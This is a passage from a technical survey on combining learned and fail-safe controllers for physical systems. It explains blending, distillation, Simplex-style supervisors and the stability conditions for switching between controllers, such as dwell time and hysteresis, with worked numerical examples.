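The gradual change also helps the network keep learning while it drives. After a hard switch, the command no longer depends on the network, so the network learns little from the moments when it was about to fail. With a blend, the network still influences the command until λ reaches 1. The blend also shrinks the network's random exploratory variations, so at λ = 0.9 only a tenth of each variation reaches the plant.

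In simulated tasks, the method protected the plant about as well as standard safety filters, and it also worked on a real cart with a pole. However, the formula for λ assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the learned command and the safe one, and the design still allows hard switches as a backup.

### Cocktail

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses reinforcement learning to set the weights, but with fewer restrictions. A weight may be negative or greater than 1, and the weights need not add up to 1. The method then clips the result to the actuator's limits. The mixture can therefore reverse an expert's command or exceed every expert's command, so the convexity condition offers no protection.

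The researchers tested the method on three simulated plants, using two experts for each plant. They measured the share of 500 random starting states from which the plant stayed safe. The table also includes an earlier method that switched between the same experts and a single network trained to imitate the mixture.

| Plant | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Switching | Mixture | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
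| Oscillator | 85.0% | 79.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| System with three variables | 91.0% | 88.6% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cart with a pole | 81.6% | 84.0% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

On the cart, the mixture also used less than half the control effort of the better expert. The differences between the mixture and its imitator are too small to mean much, because 0.8 percentage points is only four runs out of 500.

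Wang and colleagues argue that the best mixture can't be worse than the best switching rule, because switching is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. This is true, but training may not find the best mixture. The same argument applies to a network that computes commands directly. Such a network can imitate any mixture, so the best one can't be worse than the best mixture.

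The practical advantage of a mixture is that training starts from controllers that already work fairly well. The experiment does not measure this advantage because it does not compare the mixture with a single network given the same reward and extra training.

### Soft switching

A gate may need new training whenever engineers add or replace an expert. In *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters*, Ikemoto (2025) avoids this by computing the weights from prediction errors while the plant is running. The controller must swing a simulated pendulum upright and keep it there without knowing its friction or its mass, which can vary by a factor of 20.

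Ikemoto trained three experts, one for a light pendulum and two for heavy pendulums with different friction. Each expert has a matching model that predicts the pendulum's motion. The rule combines these predictions using the same weights as for the experts' commands, compares the result with the actual motion, and shifts weight towards the models that would reduce the error. This is a variant of the exponential weights above in which a model gains weight for improving the combined prediction rather than for its own accuracy.

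Each expert failed on some of the 380 combinations of mass and friction, but for every combination at least one expert succeeded. The blend met the required score on all 380. A single memoryless controller trained with domain randomization did not, even when it received the true mass and friction. Ikemoto did not test a controller with memory, which is the strongest single-controller alternative when the context is hidden.

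In another test, the mass and friction changed abruptly during the run. Unlike Rantzer's adaptive controller, the algorithm gradually discounted old errors, and the weights adapted to each change.

Near the end of the run, the pendulum was almost still, so friction hardly affected it. The two heavy models therefore predicted the same motion, and their experts received nearly equal weights. A rule that selects only one expert might have kept switching between them.

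The method assumes that engineers know the plant's equations apart from a few parameters and that the sensors measure the full state without noise. Ikemoto also points out that the mathematical guarantee covers only the prediction errors and does not imply that the plant is stable.

The plant x′ = x + b·u shows how large this gap can be. Suppose the ensemble has models and specialists for b = 1 and b = 9, and the real value is 5. Equal weights make the joint prediction perfect, because the average of 1 and 9 is 5. But the specialists' gains are 1 and 1/9, which average 5/9. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 5·(5/9), or about −1.8, so the plant is unstable although every prediction is correct. The specialist for b = 9 alone would have kept the plant stable.

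If r is the ratio between the two specialists' values of b, a perfect prediction guarantees stability for every b between them only if

(r + 1)² / (4r) < 2

which means that r must be below about 5.8. Specialists that are close enough together for selection may thus be too far apart for blending.

### Compressing the ensemble into one network

Engineers can also use an ensemble only for training. In distillation, a single network called the student learns to imitate the commands of one or more teachers, and only the student controls the plant. Cocktail used distillation as its second step to produce the imitating network in the table.

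The student network's main purpose was to make verification possible, because existing tools could not verify the mixture. Wang and colleagues trained the student on slightly disturbed measurements and penalised large network weights. Both steps reduce the student's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a small change in the measurements can alter the command.

For the oscillator, this constant was 7.6, compared with 20.5 for a student that simply copied the mixture. The researchers then computed a set of states that the oscillator never leaves once inside. This took about 32 minutes for the smoother student and 11 hours for the other. For the three-variable system, the verification tool crashed with a memory error on the plain copy but finished within minutes on the smoother student.

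Several later projects distil specialists without blending them first. In *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), the terrain under each simulated robot is known, so the simulator can assign the robot a matching teacher without a blending rule. The student learns to predict that teacher's actions and then continues with reinforcement learning, so it can improve on them.

However, training a student can reintroduce averaging. A student that minimises the squared difference from its teachers' commands does best by outputting the average of those commands for each measurement. If one teacher passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the measurements don't show which to follow, the student learns to drive straight ahead.

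A student network can match its teachers when it has enough information and capacity. *COMPASS* (2025) reports that a single navigation network for several types of robot performed about as well as the specialists it learned from, and sometimes better. The researchers attribute this to more varied training. A small network may not be enough, though. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) found that a three-layer network could not learn the skills of several humanoid experts, and used a larger transformer instead.

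In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a single student network with 9 billion parameters replaced two specialists of the same size and outperformed both. The network plans a robot's tasks and does not issue real-time motor commands, so the result is only indirect evidence for fast control loops. According to the paper, the student gains little from a mediocre teacher.

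A distilled network needs less memory than an ensemble and can be faster, but if it outputs only one command, it no longer shows when the controllers disagree. The miniature car with fixed weights used disagreement as a warning, slowing down whenever its two steering commands differed by more than a set amount.

Distillation also makes parts harder to replace. With soft switching, engineers can add or remove an expert without retraining the others. If a distilled network handles icy roads badly, they have to retrain it and verify the whole network again, including its behaviour on dry roads.

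## Handing control to one controller at a time

With selection, every command comes from a single controller, so a car that could pass an obstacle on either side will not steer into the middle. But a good controller helps only if the supervisor selects it. The supervisor has to pick a controller, recognise when none is suitable, and do both in time to prevent a violation.

### The Simplex architecture

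In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust and proposed relying on one simple component instead. Simplex is based on this principle. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

For example, suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is simple enough. A checker reads the fast program's output, and if any two items are out of order, the slow program sorts the list again. The user always gets a sorted list, usually quickly.

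A command to a plant is harder to check, because the same acceleration can be harmless on an empty road and fatal behind a truck. Simplex therefore checks the plant's state. A state is recoverable if the fail-safe controller can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. The fast controller may stay in command only if the plant will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the fast controller does until then.

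For example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its fail-safe controller brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Ignoring any lag in the brakes, it needs 20²/(2·3), or 66.7 metres, to stop. The supervisor checks every tenth of a second, and between checks the fast controller could at worst accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car would have covered 2 metres and would need another 68 to stop. The supervisor must therefore switch to the fail-safe controller as soon as the distance falls below 70 metres.

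However bad the fast controller is, it can't cause a collision as long as the supervisor's model is right. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 133 metres to stop, so switching controllers at 70 metres is far too late.

Early Simplex designs calculated an elliptical region of recoverable states. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that this region is usually very conservative, so the fast controller loses command more often than necessary. Later designs enlarged the region by calculating which states the plant can reach. The fail-safe controller could originally complete the same task as the fast one, only less well, but from the edge of the larger region it may only be able to keep the plant safe.

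Safe-visor, the design by Zhong and colleagues, also checks each command. If a command breaks the rules derived from the specification, a "safety advisor" replaces it with one that maximises the probability of meeting the specification. The method covers plants with random disturbances, so it guarantees only a probability of safety. To calculate the advisor's commands, engineers divide the possible states into cells. With 100 cells per variable, three variables need a million cells and six need a trillion. Zhong and colleagues therefore let engineers use a simplified model with fewer variables.

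Both designs require a model of the plant and a reliable measurement of its state. *Certified Control* argues that the classic safety controller is insufficient for autonomous vehicles. One difficulty is that the supervisor in the braking example works only if the obstacle 70 metres ahead has been detected. Detecting obstacles in camera images usually takes a neural network, the kind of component Simplex was meant to guard against.

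### What changes with several unverified controllers

A supervisor with one unverified controller only has to decide whether that controller may keep control. With several, it also has to rank them. If the supervisor has a correct set of recoverable states, a poor ranking reduces performance but not safety, because the switching rule works the same way whichever unverified controller is active. Without such a set, safety depends on the ranking.

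Having many candidates also makes the one with the best test results look safer than it is. Suppose 15 controllers each violate the specification in 5% of runs, and engineers test each in 100 independent runs. There is an 85% chance that at least one controller shows two violations or fewer. The supervisor would select that controller and estimate its risk at 2% or less, although it is no safer than the rest. Engineers can correct for this by testing the selected controller on new runs.

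Another problem is that a real drive shows only what happened with the controller in command, not whether another would have done better. In simulation, engineers can replay the same situation with each controller, which is one reason they train most learned supervisors there.

### Switching back with Dynamic Simplex

A supervisor also has to decide when to return control to the fast controller. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Simplex* that most earlier designs switch only from the fast controller to the slow one. With such a design, a car that switches to its slow controller in a rain shower would drive slowly for the rest of the trip. Some designs switch back, but only when every state that either controller could reach in the near future is safe, which keeps the slow controller in command longer than necessary.

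Dynamic Simplex uses a quick rule for switching to the safer controller and a slower calculation for switching back. The researchers tested it on a simulated car with a neural network as the fast controller and the simulator's autopilot as the safe one. The supervisor reevaluates which controller to use whenever the road, weather, traffic or a sensor's state changes.

While the neural network is driving, the supervisor gives each controller a score:

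score = normalised average speed − likelihood of a collision

It switches if the autopilot scores higher. A second neural network, trained on 164 hours of simulated driving, estimates both quantities, so the decision is fast.

But this rule does not limit the risk of a collision. If the fast controller's normalised speed is 0.9 and the autopilot's is 0.5 (invented figures), the fast controller stays in command until its likelihood of a collision is 40 percentage points higher than the autopilot's. Luo and colleagues assume that engineers will add a verified switching condition in real applications.

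While the autopilot is driving, the supervisor has time to plan ahead. It simulates 500 possible futures over about the next three stretches of road, with random changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations of the choices that have looked best so far. Futures with more switches get a larger penalty. Planning took about 0.94 seconds on a desktop computer. With only 100 futures it took 0.38 seconds, but the car drove slightly less safely and switched controllers more often.

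The table gives the median time in seconds to complete each track, with the number of unfinished runs out of 30 in brackets. The simpler two-way supervisor uses the quick score in both directions.

| Track | Neural network alone | Autopilot alone | One-way switching | Simpler two-way switching | Dynamic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | none finished (30) | 253 (0) | 251 (0) | 129 (2) | 152 (1) |
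| Suburb | 92 (1) | none finished (30) | none finished (30) | 108 (0) | 111 (0) |
| Motorway | 291 (1) | 607 (0) | 565 (1) | 427 (1) | 362 (0) |
| Tunnel and city | 85 (0) | 186 (0) | 146 (0) | 117 (0) | 106 (0) |

Neither controller could handle all four tracks, but the two-way supervisors completed nearly every run. The autopilot, which was supposed to be the safe controller, never finished the suburb track. Neither did the one-way supervisor, which could not switch back from the autopilot.

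Planning ahead made little difference to the number of unfinished runs when the sensors worked. When something covered the car's camera from time to time, the simpler two-way supervisor failed to finish 21 of 120 runs and Dynamic Simplex failed to finish 3. When the centre camera stayed covered, the figures were 33 and 6.

### Hand-written rules

The simplest supervisors follow rules that an engineer has written, such as "use the cautious controller on wet roads". Dynamic Simplex includes several such rules. One allows a return to the fast controller on main roads and motorways, but not at intersections, at roundabouts or during lane changes. Another treats a camera as covered if connected black areas fill more than 10% of the image.

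Engineers can read such rules, test each one and explain afterwards why the supervisor switched. But a rule can only use what the car measures, and the number of rules grows quickly when several conditions interact.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rule is useful. When Luo and colleagues removed the restrictions on where the car may switch back, travel times and safety scores barely changed on three of the four tracks. But the restrictions may still prevent accidents too rare to appear in 30 runs per track.

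### Predicting the effect of each proposed action

SIEGE, published in 2023, chooses a controller based on how well the plant is meeting its specifications. A cruise-controlled car might have a score of 15 for keeping its distance and −7 for keeping its speed, where a negative score means a violation. The method first rescales all scores to between −1 and 1.

Its developers then run many simulations and group states with similar scores. States with extreme scores get their own groups, because merging them with their neighbours would hide serious violations. An algorithm adjusts the group sizes until both the number of groups and the error from grouping are small enough. The developers also group the actions, and the simulations show which group of states tends to follow each combination of state and action.

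While the plant is running, SIEGE uses these records to predict the scores that each proposed action would lead to. It discards any action with a negative predicted score and ranks the rest by the sum of their scores. With invented figures:

| Proposed action | Predicted distance score | Predicted speed score | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Second |
| Brake hard | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | Discarded |
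| Hold speed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Chosen |

Here the sum favours the action with the smallest distance margin. If the prediction is too high by more than 0.1, the chosen action violates the distance requirement. The rule also discards the safest action for slightly violating the speed requirement. Engineers could avoid this by ranking actions by their distance score first. They would also need a fail-safe controller for when SIEGE discards every action.

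The predictions are good on average, but SIEGE's developers found that the largest errors were much bigger than the average error. As the errors grew, the plant met its specifications less often.

SIEGE can also use a coordinator, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which controller is in command. Its reward has the same equal weights and large penalty that failed to produce a good single controller, but its task is easier because it only chooses among commands from controllers that already work fairly well. In the developers' tests, coordinators did better on the main specifications than the fixed ranking rules. A coordinator can learn where the predictions are unreliable, but engineers cannot inspect its reasons as they can a table of scores.

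### Estimating each controller's risk in a context

The contextual monitor by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues selects a controller from the current conditions, such as weather, time of day, road type and the distance to the car ahead. It describes these conditions with a list of numbers ξ, and estimates the probability that controller c will violate the specification as

p_c(ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c·ξ))

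where θ_c·ξ is a weighted sum of the numbers in ξ, with a separate set of weights θ_c for each controller. This is a logistic model, which turns any weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

The monitor learns the weights in simulation:

1. Run each controller once in a random context, and record whether it violates the specification.
2. For each controller, find the weights that make the recorded results most probable.
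3. Find the pair of context and controller with the most uncertain estimate, and simulate that pair.
4. Add the result to the records, update the weights, and return to step 3 until the budget of T simulations runs out.

The uncertainty in step 3 is

√(ξᵀ H_c⁻¹ ξ), where H_c = Σ p_c(ξₛ)(1 − p_c(ξₛ)) ξₛξₛᵀ

and the sum covers all earlier runs of controller c. The uncertainty is high when the controller has few runs in similar contexts. If ξ is just the number 1, the formula reduces to 1/√(n·p(1 − p)) after n runs, so four times as many runs halve the uncertainty. This approach comes from research on contextual bandits, which are problems where a program learns which option is best in each situation by trying them out. In their main experiments, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues used 1,000 simulations and updated the weights after every 25.

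On the road, the monitor chooses the controller with the lowest estimated probability of a violation. If even that probability is above a limit ε, it switches to the fail-safe controller.

Suppose rain intensity r runs from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum is −5 + 4r for controller A and always −3 for controller B. A's estimated risk rises from 0.7% in dry weather to 27% in the heaviest rain, while B's is always 4.7%. With ε = 5%, the monitor uses A up to r = 0.5 and B beyond that. With ε = 3%, the car never uses B, its rain specialist, and the fail-safe controller takes over from r = 0.38. Lowering the limit causes more false alarms, and it makes the car safer only if the fail-safe controller is safer than B.

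In one simulated run on a wet day, the monitor used one controller on a straight road behind another car and a second at an intersection. After the intersection, it switched briefly back to the first and then to a third. The confidence in the chosen controller, 1 − p_c(ξ), never fell below 97.8%, so the fail-safe controller would not have been used with any ε above 2.2%. Each choice takes about 4.5 microseconds, compared with about 205 for a monitor based on a neural network.

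The fail-safe controller in these tests relies on the simulator's lane-following program. Dynamic Simplex also uses the simulator's autopilot, which gets information such as traffic sign positions directly from the simulator. A real car would need a fail-safe controller that works from the car's sensors, and separate evidence that this controller is safe.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues proved a limit on the monitor's regret. Regret is the difference between the chosen controller's probability of a violation and that of the best available controller, in the context where this difference is largest. After T simulations, it is at most of order

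√(log²T / T)

which equals log T/√T. Increasing the number of simulations from 1,000 to 100,000 makes this expression six times smaller.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The logistic model correctly describes every controller's probability of a violation.
- The true weights and the numbers that describe contexts stay within fixed limits.
- Each simulation tests the most uncertain pair of context and controller.

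The bound also holds only with a chosen probability 1 − δ, because an unlucky series of simulations can mislead the monitor. The proof uses the average of all the estimates made during training, while the experiments use the latest estimate. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues expect the average and the latest estimate to become nearly equal after many simulations.

The bound contains constants that can be large, such as √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that the model allows and p is the probability of a violation. If p can be as low as 0.1%, √κ is about 32. The bound also grows with the number of controllers and the number of features that describe a context. For very reliable controllers, it may therefore be too loose to be useful until the number of simulations is very large.

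A monitor can have low regret and still allow many accidents. If every controller crashes in half of its runs in dense fog, the monitor's regret in fog is zero whichever one it chooses. The fail-safe controller can prevent these crashes, but only if the estimated risk is accurate enough to trigger it.

The guarantee also covers only what the model includes. The monitor in the driving tests distinguishes 14 combinations of weather and time of day, and it has no input for worn tyres or ice. If tyre wear matters, the car can be in one of these 14 contexts and still behave in a way that no simulation covered. The monitor would still output the risk it learned for good tyres.

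Extrapolation can be just as misleading. Suppose a controller's weighted sum is −2 − 2v, and training covered values of v from 0 to 1. The estimated risk is 1.8% at v = 1 and 0.03% at v = 3, so the monitor gives its lowest risk estimates where it has no data. A logistic model with v as its only feature also cannot describe a controller that performs well at middle values of v but badly at low and high ones. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues suggest first using a neural network to convert the context into more useful features, but the guarantee then requires the logistic model to hold for those features.

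### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A supervisor can instead check whether the present measurements resemble the training data, without estimating how well any controller would do. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) presents such a supervisor for a simulated particle accelerator ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data). A learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets that keep the particle beam narrow. The alternative is extremum seeking, a slower method that adjusts the magnets by trial and error and needs no model of the accelerator.

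The supervisor observes the shape of the beam at 4,000 points. A neural network trained on 680,000 normal beam profiles compresses each profile into three numbers z. The supervisor then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance

d² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

where m is the average of z for normal profiles and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the three numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single number, d is simply how many standard deviations z lies from the average. The learned controller stays in command while d² is at most a threshold τ. Above τ, extremum seeking takes over, starting from the magnet settings that the learned controller recommends.

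Saxena and Scheinker created unfamiliar profiles by moving one magnet by up to a metre. The distance d was mostly between 2 and 4 for normal profiles and rose to between 5 and 6 when the magnet had moved furthest. The supervisor had no direct information about the magnet's position and detected the change only from the shape of the beam.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and late detection. If the three numbers follow a normal distribution exactly, about one normal profile in 900 has a distance above 4, and about one in 65,000 has one above 5. With ten independent checks per second, the lower threshold would cause a false alarm about every minute and a half, and the higher one about every two hours. But a threshold of 5 would leave the learned controller in control until the magnet had moved most of the way.

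The experiment shows that the distance grows when the accelerator changes. It does not show that switching protects the beam, because Saxena and Scheinker left a test of the complete control loop to future work. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger, since a learned controller may cope well with a new situation or fail in one that was common in training.

A detector of this kind could still be useful alongside the contextual monitor. The monitor estimates risk in known contexts, and the detector can switch to the fail-safe controller when the measurements look unlike anything in the training data. Neither would detect worn tyres until they affected a measurement.

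### The cost of a late switch

The plant x′ = x + b·u shows how little time a supervisor may have to switch controllers. Suppose b is 1, the specialist with gain k = 1 is in control, and b suddenly changes to 3 when the error is 1. Each step now multiplies the error by −2, so its size grows to 2, 4 and 8. If the specification limits the error to 5, the supervisor can switch up to two steps late. Once it switches to the specialist for b = 3, the error disappears in one step.

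A single controller with the shared gain of 1/2 needs no supervisor here, and its error never exceeds 1. It removes the error more slowly than an ensemble whose supervisor switches to the right specialist in time, but it is safer if the supervisor might react too late.

A supervisor could detect the change after the first step, because its model for b = 1 predicts an error of 0 and the measured error is −2. When measurements are noisy, a single surprising value may be a false alarm, so engineers often require several in a row before the supervisor switches controllers. Suppose the supervisor checks ten times a second, and noise alone causes an alarm in 1% of checks, independently each time.

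| Alarms in a row before a switch | Largest error after b changes | Average time between false switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 28 hours |

With a limit of 5, the engineers cannot wait for a third alarm, so they have to accept a false switch about every 17 minutes or find a better detector. In this plant a false switch only slows the control, because the gain of 1/3 also works when b is 1.

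The time available to switch controllers depends on how much the context changes. If b rises from 1 to 2.5 instead of 3, each step multiplies the size of the error by 1.5, and the supervisor can be three steps late. If b rises to 9, the first step takes the error to 8, and no supervisor that waits for evidence can prevent the violation. An ensemble therefore needs specialists that can keep the system safe after a sudden change of context until the supervisor replaces them.

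Delay builds up before and after the switch. Dynamic Simplex's detector for unfamiliar camera images adds up evidence over time, which makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. To save energy, the system does not run both controllers all the time, so a controller has to process the car's recent measurements for a while before it can take over. After the switch, the plant still needs time to respond, as the cruise-controlled car does.

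### How production driving systems choose

Carmakers and their suppliers have begun to run learned and hand-written driving software in parallel. In its announcement of the Mercedes-Benz CLA's driver-assistance system, NVIDIA describes a learned system that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that provides redundancy and guardrails. The system is level 2, so a human driver must supervise it at all times. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports the same pairing in a level 4 car, which is designed to drive itself without a human ready to take over.

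In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also mentions "independent safety checks" on the learned driving model. These statements describe a form of Simplex, but they give neither the confidence threshold nor the rule for switching back. The source of the confidence estimate matters because a network's own estimate gives no warning when the network is confidently wrong.

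Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a method in which a primary system and a fallback system can each plan a path for the car. A third system, the guardian, checks whether the primary system's path is safe and feasible but plans no path itself. The car follows the primary system's path unless the guardian finds a problem, in which case it follows the fallback system's path.

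For yes-or-no decisions, this gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera system is the primary, radar is the guardian and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, is the fallback. If the camera and radar outputs agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they differ, the car follows the lidar output, which always matches one of the other two because there are only two options.

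A vote can fail when there are more than two options, because each system may choose a different one. Mobileye gives the shape of the lane ahead as an important case where the answer is not yes or no. The guardian avoids this problem because it only has to accept or reject the primary's path. It can accept a path to the left of an obstacle even if it would also have accepted one to the right.

The car follows a bad path only if at least two of the three systems fail. This can happen in three ways: the primary plans a bad path and the guardian misses it, the guardian catches the bad path but the fallback fails, or the guardian wrongly rejects a good path and the fallback fails. If each system failed independently in 1% of situations, the car would follow a bad path in about 0.03% of them. Failures with a common cause would raise this figure, which is a reason to give the three systems different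 sensors.

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the whole system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to take no unreasonable risks. The second requirement matters for a supervisor because the system could have a good average time between failures even if its switching rule repeatedly fails in the same avoidable situation.

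## Keeping the loop stable when control changes hands

Repeatedly switching between the controllers in an ensemble can make the plant unstable, even if each controller would stabilise it on its own.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Suppose two errors, x and y, describe the state of a plant. Under controller 1, the state (x, y) becomes (2y, 0) at the next step, and under controller 2 it becomes (0, 2x). The corresponding matrices are

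A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Each controller alone brings any state to zero in two steps, because A₁² and A₂² are both zero. The table shows what happens if the supervisor alternates between them at every step.

| Step | Controller | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

When control switches between the two controllers at every step, the error x grows by a factor of 4 every two steps. Each controller doubles the error while moving it to the other variable. It would remove the error on the next step, but the other controller has taken over by then. If each controller stays in control for two steps, the state reaches zero.

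Paxman and Vinnicombe give a more physical example in *Stability of Reset Switching Systems*. Their plant behaves like a weight on a spring with little friction, and two controllers push the weight back with gains of 2 and 4. Adding the plant's own stiffness of 1 gives a total stiffness of 3 or 5. Either controller alone brings the weight to rest. But suppose the supervisor switches to the stiffer controller whenever the spring is fully stretched, and to the softer one whenever the weight passes the middle. The first switch adds energy to the stretched spring, while the second removes none because the spring is slack. By a rough calculation, each swing is about 10% wider than the last, despite the friction.

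### An energy that every controller reduces

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, a number computed from the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the loop runs, much like the energy of a swing with friction. If the same V falls under every controller, it is called a common Lyapunov function. It then keeps falling however the supervisor switches between controllers, so switching cannot cause instability.

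In the plant x′ = x + b·u with b fixed, every stabilising gain reduces |x|, so a supervisor can switch between such gains as often as it likes. The two matrices have no common Lyapunov function, because V would have to fall at every step while the state grew. They do have separate ones:

V₁ = x² + 5y² and V₂ = 5x² + y²

Controller 1 reduces V₁ and controller 2 reduces V₂, each by at least 20% per step. But when controller 2 hands over to controller 1 at (0, 2), V₂ is 4 and V₁ is 20. This fivefold increase at each switch outweighs the 20% reduction.

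Paxman and Vinnicombe cite a theorem that a set of linear loops has a common Lyapunov function whenever every pattern of switching between them is stable. That function may not be quadratic, however, and quadratic functions are the easiest to search for, so failing to find a quadratic one doesn't prove that switching is dangerous. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) describes deciding the stability of switched systems as inherently difficult in general, even when each part is linear.

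### Minimum dwell time

Without a common Lyapunov function, engineers can require each controller to stay in command for a minimum number of steps τ, called the dwell time. For a stable linear loop, there are constants κ ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

size of the state after t steps ≤ κ · ρᵗ · size at the start

Here κ allows for temporary growth and ρ describes the eventual decay. If the same constants hold for every controller, each stay of τ steps or more multiplies the size by at most κρ^τ. The loop is stable if this factor is below 1, which means

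τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

For the two matrices, κ = 20 and ρ = 0.1 satisfy the inequality and give τ > 1.3, which means a wait of two steps. The constants κ = 4 and ρ = 0.5 also satisfy it but give three steps. Engineers need constants that are correct for every controller, and looser constants mean a longer wait. Every controller must also stabilise the plant in its current context.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) tested this rule on a simulated plant with two state variables and four stable controllers. Alternating between two of these controllers at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps. With κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, the formula gives 6.6, so the simulation used a dwell time of seven steps. Alternating every two steps would already be stable for that pair, but the formula has to cover all four controllers and every permitted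 switching pattern.

A dwell time that only just meets the condition can still allow large errors. In this experiment, a random disturbance of up to 0.2 acts on the plant at every step. If the state starts at zero, the guaranteed limit on its size is about 4.7 under a single controller. Nakamura and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 289 with a dwell time of seven steps and 34 with fourteen. The state may never come near these limits, but a safety case that relies on the guarantee has to use them.

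Engineers can also calculate a separate dwell time for each handover. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) does this for linear plants with unknown dynamics, using constants for the outgoing and incoming controllers. A controller that settles quickly can then hand over sooner.

### Average dwell time and switching margins

With a fixed dwell time, the active controller's performance may become unacceptable before the supervisor is allowed to replace it, according to *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003). In a nonlinear plant, the state may even grow without limit within a finite time.

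Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching only has to be slow on average. Their rule limits the number of switches N in any period of length T:

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and the chatter bound N₀ allows occasional bursts. With τ = 10 seconds and N₀ = 3, the loop can switch controllers up to nine times in a minute, including three times almost at once.

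The proof gives each controller its own Lyapunov function. Suppose each function falls at a rate a while its controller is in command, and a switch multiplies the value by at most μ. Over a period T with N switches, the value changes by a factor of at most μᴺ·e^(−aT). The decay wins in the long run if

τ > ln μ / a

Linear loops with a stable controller always have such a τ, whatever the chatter bound. For nonlinear loops, Hespanha and Morse have to assume that suitable Lyapunov functions exist.

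With an average dwell time of two steps and a chatter bound of 5, a burst of switching can still make the state in the matrix example grow about a thousandfold before the rule forces a controller to stay for two steps. Engineers also can't assume that a fixed dwell time that keeps a system stable will do so as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example of a system that is stable with a certain fixed dwell time but not with the same value as an average.

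A switching margin, or hysteresis, can slow switching without a timer. Suppose the supervisor scores each controller by E, the recent sum of squared errors made by that controller's model of the plant. Without a margin, two controllers with nearly equal scores may swap command at every small fluctuation. With a margin h, the supervisor switches to controller q only if

(1 + h)·E_q ≤ E_current

A sudden large error can still trigger a switch at once. Hespanha and Morse showed that, with m controllers and a forgetting rate λ for old errors, this rule guarantees an average dwell time of

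ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

With a switching margin of h = 0.5, four controllers, and old errors losing half their weight every 35 seconds, the guaranteed average time between switches is about 5 seconds. With 15 controllers it falls to 1.4 seconds, so a larger ensemble needs a wider margin or slower forgetting. Either remedy also delays the switch when the context really changes.

### Why a longer wait can also be dangerous

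The dwell-time condition no longer protects the plant if a sudden change of context makes the active controller unsuitable. Suppose the state then grows by 50% per step, and the specification limits it to ten times its size at the time of the change. The state crosses that limit on the sixth step. If the dwell time is seven steps and the last switch came just before the change, the supervisor cannot switch controllers until after the violation.

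A fixed dwell time therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If g is the growth per step under the wrong controller, s the present size of the state and L the largest size allowed, the dwell time has to satisfy

log κ / log(1/ρ) < τ ≤ log(L/s) / log g

and the time needed to detect the change reduces the right-hand side further. In this example, the lower limit is 6.6 steps and the upper one 5.7, so no fixed dwell time works.

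The same conflict appears in the bound Nakamura and colleagues proved on their method's extra cost compared with the best single controller. One part of the bound grows in proportion to the dwell time, because the supervisor has to keep a controller it would otherwise replace. Another part shrinks as the dwell time increases, because using each controller for longer keeps the state smaller. When they chose costs that encouraged switching between two incompatible controllers, removing the minimum dwell time made both the cost and the state much larger. Removing it made little difference with more ordinary costs.

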